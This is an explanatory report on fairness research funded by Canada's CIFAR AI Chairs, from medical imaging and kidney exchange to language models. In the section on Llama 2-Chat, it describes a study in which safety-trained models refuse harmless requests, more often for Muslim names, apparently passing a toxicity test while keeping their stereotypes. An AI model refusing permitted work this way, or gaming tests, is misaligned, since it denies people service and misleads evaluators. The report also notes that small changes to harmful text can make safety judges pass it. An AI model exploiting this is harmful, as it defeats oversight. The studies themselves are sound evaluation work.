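*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues including Ghassemi and Seyyed-Kalantari, tested whether neural networks could be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. It measured success by AUC, which here is roughly the chance that a network gives a higher "Black" score to a random Black patient than to a random patient of another race. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The X-ray and CT results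 held up at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

The researchers then looked for an explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body size together gave about 0.65. Removing the bone-density information from the Boston images left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance.

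The more important question for fairness is whether a network learns to recognize race without being trained to. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained to find disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86, so the disease network had evidently encoded a good deal about race.

The network did not necessarily use race in its diagnoses, but Gichoya and colleagues warn that nobody could easily tell if it did, because a radiologist can't detect a patient's race from the same image. The information would also be difficult to remove, since it is spread across the whole image and much of it remains after blurring or cropping.

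The finding may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race less well, and that the race predictions did not carry over well between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks were predicting other traits that tend to differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues had tested several such traits for X-rays and found that they explained little, but a combination of unmeasured traits could still explain part of the X-ray result.

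### A fix that works in one hospital

If networks use race, sex or age as a shortcut to a diagnosis, one remedy is to train them not to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), with Ghassemi as senior author, tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute and the training method. Some methods gave more weight to smaller groups, and others used an adversary to remove group information, much as Madras and colleagues had.

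With ordinary training, the gaps in missed disease reached 30 percent between the youngest and oldest adults. Networks that encoded more about a protected attribute also tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding" and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. A correlation can't prove that the shortcut caused the gap, but it is stronger evidence than the presence of racial information alone.

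The remedies worked on new patients from the same hospital. In detecting enlarged hearts, for instance, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 percent between the youngest and oldest patients, and the best corrected networks closed it with little loss of overall accuracy. But for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, as one would expect from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem.

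Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, including ones in Spain and Vietnam. The networks that were most accurate in Boston were generally the most accurate elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, there was only a weak positive correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere.

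One network that predicted "no finding" was transferred in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, its underdiagnosis rate was almost the same for men and women. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women.

A hospital that buys such a network usually can't retrain it, so Yang and colleagues asked how a developer should choose among networks before seeing the new hospital's data. Across 42 tests, choosing the network that encoded the least about the protected attribute gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best on average.

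This bears on the dispute over Zemel's approach. For a hospital that only wants equal error rates and can measure them, leftover group information is harmless as long as its patients and equipment stay the same. When they change, the leftover information seems to be a liability, and removing it has a practical benefit that a test in the original hospital would not reveal. Yang and colleagues don't recommend removing it everywhere, since sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk. They want hospitals to keep measuring error rates by group after they start using a model.

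### Advice that tells people what to do

A biased model might do little harm if the people using it ignored its mistakes. In 2021, Adam and colleagues tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

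Some participants had no AI advice. The others saw advice from either an unbiased model or one that recommended calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers made the biased model by retraining GPT-2, an early language model, on only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice either recommended an action, such as calling for police help, or only flagged a risk of violence.

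The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1.5 would mean, for example, that the chance of a police call was 50 percent for one group and 40 percent for the other.

| Participants | Comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American vs. Caucasian | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
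| Others | African-American vs. Caucasian | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others | Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain. Clinical experience gave little protection.

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own judgment. This is encouraging, but the margins of error for the two styles overlap (for clinicians judging African-American men, 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags), so the difference between styles is less certain than it looks in the table. Participants without clinical training also paid little attention to flags, even from the unbiased model, and people who ignore flags avoid being biased by them but also get no help from them. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased flags, though less than to unbiased recommendations,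 so the case for flags is stronger in a hospital.

The baseline result also needs some caution because the summaries stated race openly, which may have put participants on guard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have revealed biases that the experiment missed.

### The way patients write

Ghassemi's recent work has moved to language models that give medical advice. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to patients' messages that should make no medical difference, and examined whether the changes affected men and women differently. Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that typos, extra white space, missing gender markers, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language could distort a model's treatment recommendations.

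Doctors might react to such changes too, so the group next compared doctors with the models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five language models whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. They used the majority vote of three physicians on the original wording as the correct answer. The researchers then swapped or removed the patient's gender, or had GPT-4o rewrite the message in a more colorful or more uncertain tone.

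On the original wording, GPT-4o matched the correct answers 91.7 percent of the time, and the physicians did so 90.5 percent of the time. With a colorful tone, GPT-4o lost 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was the least accurate on the original wording but never lost more than 4 points. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and changes in wording often made this worse.

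Rewriting a message might accidentally change the medical facts, since a patient who sounds more frightened may also seem sicker. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, partly because the analysis excluded cases in which their majority answer had changed.

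For GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, tone mattered more than gender, so a fairness test that only swapped "he" and "she" would have missed the larger effect. Sensitivity to tone could be unfair too, depending on who writes in which way, which the study did not measure. If women or people with less education more often write anxiously or informally, they would get less reliable advice even when their messages didn't state their gender or education. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the effect may be quite different in the models patients use now.

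### Frank Rudzicz

Frank Rudzicz works mostly on speech, language and surgical safety, and less on fairness. CIFAR renewed Rudzicz's Chair in 2023. Rudzicz has moved from Toronto to Dalhousie University in Halifax, so this Chair, unlike Ghassemi's, stayed in Canada.

The main technical contribution on fairness is a 2020 study of clinical text by Chen, Rudzicz and three colleagues. They used hospital records that combine tables of data with written notes, and compared two ways of making predictions fairer: adjusting a finished model's predictions to bring groups closer to equalized odds, and removing bias from the word embeddings that represent the notes. They found that the second method could balance accuracy and fairness well, even though it doesn't aim for equal error rates.

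This need not conflict with Gonen and Goldberg's results. They tested what a classifier could recover from debiased embeddings, while Chen and colleagues looked at errors in medical predictions.

Also in 2020, Rudzicz and Raeein Saqur wrote about the ethics of AI in surgery. They started from the four usual principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. They considered algorithmic bias under these principles and discussed how the ethical questions change as surgical systems become more autonomous. They thought the rules would need continual revision because the systems keep changing.

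Rudzicz has also worked on AI standards, including with a subcommittee of the Standards Council of Canada. Standards can influence developers who never read fairness research, but because committees write them, it is hard to trace a particular rule to one member.

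## Golnoosh Farnadi and the program's turn toward safety, 2021 to 2026

Golnoosh Farnadi has been a Chair at Mila since 2021, and CIFAR renewed the award in 2025. Farnadi is an assistant professor of computer science at McGill University in Montreal and founded the EQUAL lab, which studies bias in AI. Zemel and Ghassemi have mostly studied predictions, but a bank or hospital must then decide how to use them. According to CIFAR's *Golnoosh Farnadi*, those decisions should be fair too, so Farnadi combines machine learning with operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation.

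### A lottery for kidneys

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but is not a medical match. Kidney exchange programs let such pairs trade donors. Suppose pair A can swap with pair B or pair C, but B and C cannot swap with each other. Either swap gives two transplants, so a program that only maximizes transplants leaves the choice to its software. If the software always picks A and B, the patient in pair C gets no transplant. A coin toss would give the patients in B and C a 50% chance each, and there would still be two transplants.

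Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (2021), turned this idea into a general method. They first list every plan that achieves the maximum number of transplants, then give each plan S a probability δ<sub>S</sub>. The chance of a transplant for patient v is the total probability of the plans that include v:

p(v) = Σ<sub>S: v∈S</sub> δ<sub>S</sub>.

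In the example, if the swap between A and B has probability q, the chances of getting a transplant are 1 for A, q for B and 1 − q for C. They always add up to 2, the number of transplants, so the lottery only changes who is likely to get one.

The researchers tried several ways to choose the probabilities. One maximizes the lowest chance, which here means q = ½. Another minimizes the sum of squared differences from the average chance and also gives ½. A third minimizes the sum of absolute differences, which is ⅔ for every q from ⅓ to ⅔. Under this third rule, a lottery that gives B twice C's chance can still be optimal.

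Drawing every plan with equal probability is simpler but can be less fair. In one of the paper's examples, the three best plans treat patients 1, 2 and 3; patients 2, 3 and 4; and patients 3, 4 and 6. An equal draw gives patients 1 and 6 a one-third chance of treatment. Drawing between only the first and last plans gives all five patients at least a one-half chance.

Ties like these are very common. Farnadi and colleagues tested 600 pools of 20 to 70 members and found an average of more than 600,000 plans tied for best in the largest pools. Many of those plans treated the same patients through different swaps, but there were still thousands of distinct sets of patients. With ordinary software, the worst-off patient's chance of treatment approached zero as the pools grew. Changing the random seed did not help, because the software kept returning the same plan.

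They also compared the lottery with a rule that favors patients who are hard to match. In one set of 70-member pools, 58 percent of those patients received transplants under that rule, compared with 49 percent under the lottery and 46 percent with ordinary software. But the rule produced fewer transplants overall, with an average of 23.7 compared with 24.3 under the lottery.

The lottery does not reduce the number of transplants, because it leaves out patients who appear in none of the best plans. Accepting one transplant fewer than the maximum brought 98 to 99 percent of patients into at least one plan. In *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022) extended the lottery to plans with fewer transplants than the maximum and to larger pools, for which the first method often could not list all the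 best plans within 30 minutes. Computing time is still a concern in the field, and *Fairness Without Discrimination* describes fairness for individual patients as resource intensive.

Unlike the framework of Dwork and colleagues, the lottery needs no measure of how similar two people are, because it gives everyone in the pool an equal claim. That avoids a hard problem, but treating all claims as equal is a moral choice, and a patient close to death may reasonably object to it. A program can rank plans by other medical criteria first and use the lottery only for ties. Farnadi and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers a single round of matching and does not account for patients whose health worsens while they wait.

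In *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, Zhang, Dai and Li (2025) object that the usual individual and group criteria ignore race and gender. They want the outcome to be independent of such traits among patients who are equally hard to match. The lottery does not guarantee this. If Black patients were left out of every best plan more often than equally hard-to-match white patients, they would get fewer kidneys even if the draw were fair.

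The paper came out the year Farnadi became a Chair, but its acknowledgments list other funders and not CIFAR, so it is weak evidence of what her Chair funding supported.

### Safety training that refuses some people more

The connection to the program is clearer in Farnadi's work on language models. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) credits part of its funding to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, although this could be Farnadi's co-author Jackie Cheung, who is also a Chair.

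Chehbouni and colleagues studied Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots from Meta. Meta had trained the models to avoid toxic output and reported that none of their answers to ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, were toxic. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to pass the test without losing the stereotypes. They took the hateful examples behind ToxiGen, identified the stereotype in each and wrote a harmless, unfinished sentence that touched on it. For instance, they turned a joke about Arabs and terrorism into the start of a sentence about someone getting into a plane. They filled in names associated with ten groups, along with common white American names for comparison. Four models completed 1,792 such sentences three times each, and at least two people labeled every answer.

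Llama 1, an earlier model with less safety training, gave harmful answers 6 percent of the time. The Llama 2 models gave almost none, but they often refused to answer. The largest refused 35 percent of the time, and in another 9 percent of cases its explanation for refusing was harmful. The model suggested an art class when the sentence was about John signing up his children for an activity, but when the name was Mohammed, it declined to suggest anything that might promote violence.

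Refusal rates also differed by group. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 22 percent of sentences with Muslim names and 2 percent of those with white names. For the largest model, the figures were 40 and 26 percent. Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that training against insulting stereotypes had led to a different harm, which was worse service for the people stereotyped. A standard toxicity classifier rated every answer as non-toxic because the refusals were polite, so it did not detect the problem.

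Fairness definitions conflict in the loan example but not here, because only the name changes. It is hard to think of a good reason to refuse Mohammed more often than John.

The exact percentages are less reliable. The researchers used only a few names per group, and the choice mattered, since the models refused Mohammed and Fatima more often than Shaheen and Jafar. They also did the labeling themselves and could see the names. They wrote every sentence around a stereotype, so the results don't show how often the models refuse ordinary requests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

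### Language models as judges

The classifier's failure is part of a wider problem, because researchers now often use one language model to grade another. Hall and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini label reasoning as biased or unbiased. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which also had Chair funding, argues that this practice has spread faster than the evidence for it.

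They borrow two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. They question four common assumptions about language models as judges: that they can substitute for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they can safely be used at scale, and that they are cheap.

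The usual evidence for the first assumption is that a model's scores correlate with human ratings. This correlation means little if the model and the people are rating different things. In SummEval, a popular test of summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries at once. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that gave the task to language models. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but confused poor fluency with a speech disorder, and the third gave no definition.

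On capability, studies they cite found that models used as judges favor longer answers and answers in certain positions. In one of these studies, small changes to harmful text made safety judges pass up to 100 percent of it as harmless. Using models at scale can make the problem worse, because if closely related models write the training data and grade the result, a high grade may only reflect their similarity. Although the models cost less than human raters, they use energy and threaten the income of poorly paid online workers.

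Few researchers had studied whether the judges are fair, but some had found that the verdicts shift when a text mentions someone's identity. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech, partly because of their backgrounds, and a judge that always gives the same answer hides that disagreement.

The paper reviews selected, widely cited work and reports no new experiments. It shows that these failures happen, but not how often they would affect a careful evaluation with a current model.

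A follow-up, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), proposes 45 questions for researchers who use such judges. Some are routine, such as which version of the model they used, while others concern whose values the criteria embed and whether the thing should be evaluated at all. The questions should help researchers who want to use these judges well. A company selling the model under test has less reason to answer them candidly, and the 2025 paper had already called for independent ways of evaluating commercial systems.

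### The larger budget and its evaluation

Farnadi became a Chair just as the government was expanding the national AI strategy. The strategy's second phase has a budget of $443.8 million for 2021 to 2031, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). The money supports three pillars: commercialization, standards, and talent and research. CIFAR received $208 million, nearly half the total, for the Chairs and related research and training. The Standards Council of Canada received $8.6 million, about 2 percent. None of the pillars is devoted to ethics, though the strategy's stated purposes include the responsible adoption of AI.

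The evaluation's cover is dated January 2025, but the evaluation includes activities up to March 31, 2025, so it probably came out later. Its eleven questions are on topics such as investment, commercialization, collaboration, training and Canada's international standing. None is about ethics or fairness, and neither is among the strategy's intended outcomes. The evaluators also left out the standards pillar because the council is a Crown corporation.

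They nevertheless credit the strategy with advancing "ethics, and safety", mainly on the basis of interviews and surveys. The closest thing to a measurement is a count of the institutes' joint projects on AI's effects on society, which numbered 14 to 25 a year against a target of two. That target suggests low expectations, since the three institutes had 360 research teams in 2023–24. In a survey of companies that worked with the institutes, 22 percent said they had become better at AI ethics and governance, compared with 64 percent for building models.

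The evaluation also reports that 61 percent of Chairs in 2023–24 belonged to groups that face discrimination. This figure describes the researchers and can't show whether their algorithms treat people fairly.

The government counted partnerships, patents, products and jobs. Because governments tend to measure what they most want, these choices support a criticism associated with the policy researchers Ana Brandusescu and Blair Attard-Frost that Canada's AI funding puts economic aims first.

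The program's defenders answer that good researchers have to come first. "Our focus has always been on people," Elissa Strome said in an announcement by CIFAR (2026), and according to a comment in BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*, policy, like commercialization, depends on strong research. The evaluation partly supports this view. People interviewed for it said that five years of flexible funding let Chairs move quickly into subjects such as AI safety, and 42 percent of the Chairs surveyed said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Such funding allows changes like Farnadi's move from work on kidneys to work on chatbots. But this freedom also means that the amount of fairness research depends on whom the institutes nominate and what those people find interesting.

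The evaluators found one gap related to ethics. International work on responsible AI had become essential, but the strategy had not fully funded it, so CIFAR was covering some of the cost from its own budget. The evaluators recommended looking for ways to support this work specifically.

### Fairness inside AI safety

CIFAR had long called fairness and related subjects "responsible AI". Its web profiles under that heading, as archived in May 2025, covered four Chairs, but not Farnadi, Zemel, Ghassemi or Rudzicz. By then much of the new money was going to "AI safety".

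The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 with $50 million, and CIFAR runs its research program. Two Chairs lead the program: Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist who works on privacy and security, and Catherine Régis, a law professor. In Brooks's (2024) interview, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, Papernot listed fairness among the aims of the work, along with robustness, privacy and transparency, and Régis spoke of preventing human rights violations. Their idea of safety thus leaves room for fairness, but as one of many competing aims.

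In June 2025 ten projects received the first grants, worth $100,000 each, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Their subjects included misinformation, privacy, attacks on language models and automated chemistry laboratories, but none was mainly about unequal treatment of groups.

One of the next two projects, Mitigating Dialect Bias, began in November 2025 with $700,000 over two years, some of it from Canada's International Development Research Centre. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, who led the underdiagnosis study, directs it with Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University. Neither is a Chair, but Wenhu Chen, a member of the project, is. The project concerns Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that language models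 trained on standard English often mistake such dialects for toxic or offensive language, which can lead to censorship on social media. A filter with this fault violates equalized odds because it has a higher false-positive rate for Pidgin speakers, meaning that it flags more of their non-toxic posts as toxic. The team plans to build the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin with help from people in Nigeria. It also plans to build free tools for developers.

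In February 2026 CIFAR (2026) announced four projects, funded at $165,000 each, on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. In March it gave more than $1 million to eight projects on the social aspects of AI safety. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) had invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, much as the AI & Society program had once brought such researchers together for workshops.

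Several of the eight are close to fairness research, judging by their descriptions in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). Matt Ratto and the Chair Zhijing Jin want to improve language models' grasp of social context so that the models are less likely to reproduce harmful biases. Another team is designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI. A third, which includes Zemel's former co-author Elliot Creager, is using voting methods to let communities influence how a model behaves. Most of the others deal with persuasion, misinformation or trust.

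The projects announced from June 2025 to March 2026 total about $4 million. Mitigating Dialect Bias, the project closest to the work of Farnadi and Ghassemi, accounts for roughly a sixth of that.

The Chairs program has continued to grow. In May 2026 the government announced $24 million for 42 new and renewed Chairs, bringing the total to 143. Thirty-two of the 42 are at Amii, according to CTV News' *Feds pledge $24M to further increase Canadian AI research*. One of the new Chairs is Attard-Frost, whom The Logic calls "a prominent voice in Canadian AI policy debates". The appointment gives a policy scholar who is also a critic the same kind of award as the computer scientists, though it doesn't address the criticism of how the money is divided.

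Ministers' language also changed. In 2021 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, linked the Chairs to human rights, inclusion and diversity. In 2026 the new minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of "our values of innovation and safety", as quoted in Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment*. One phrase is weak evidence of a change in priorities, and Solomon had said in November 2025 that AI safety tools should also make the technology fairer.

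In June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney presented a new national strategy, *AI for All*. It will raise the number of Chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. In September, Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna (2026) urged the government in *Inclusive AI* to make dialect bias a pillar of its strategy, using African American English as their example. AJung Moon became a Chair that autumn. Moon had helped write the classification of harms that Chehbouni and colleagues used in their study of Llama 2.
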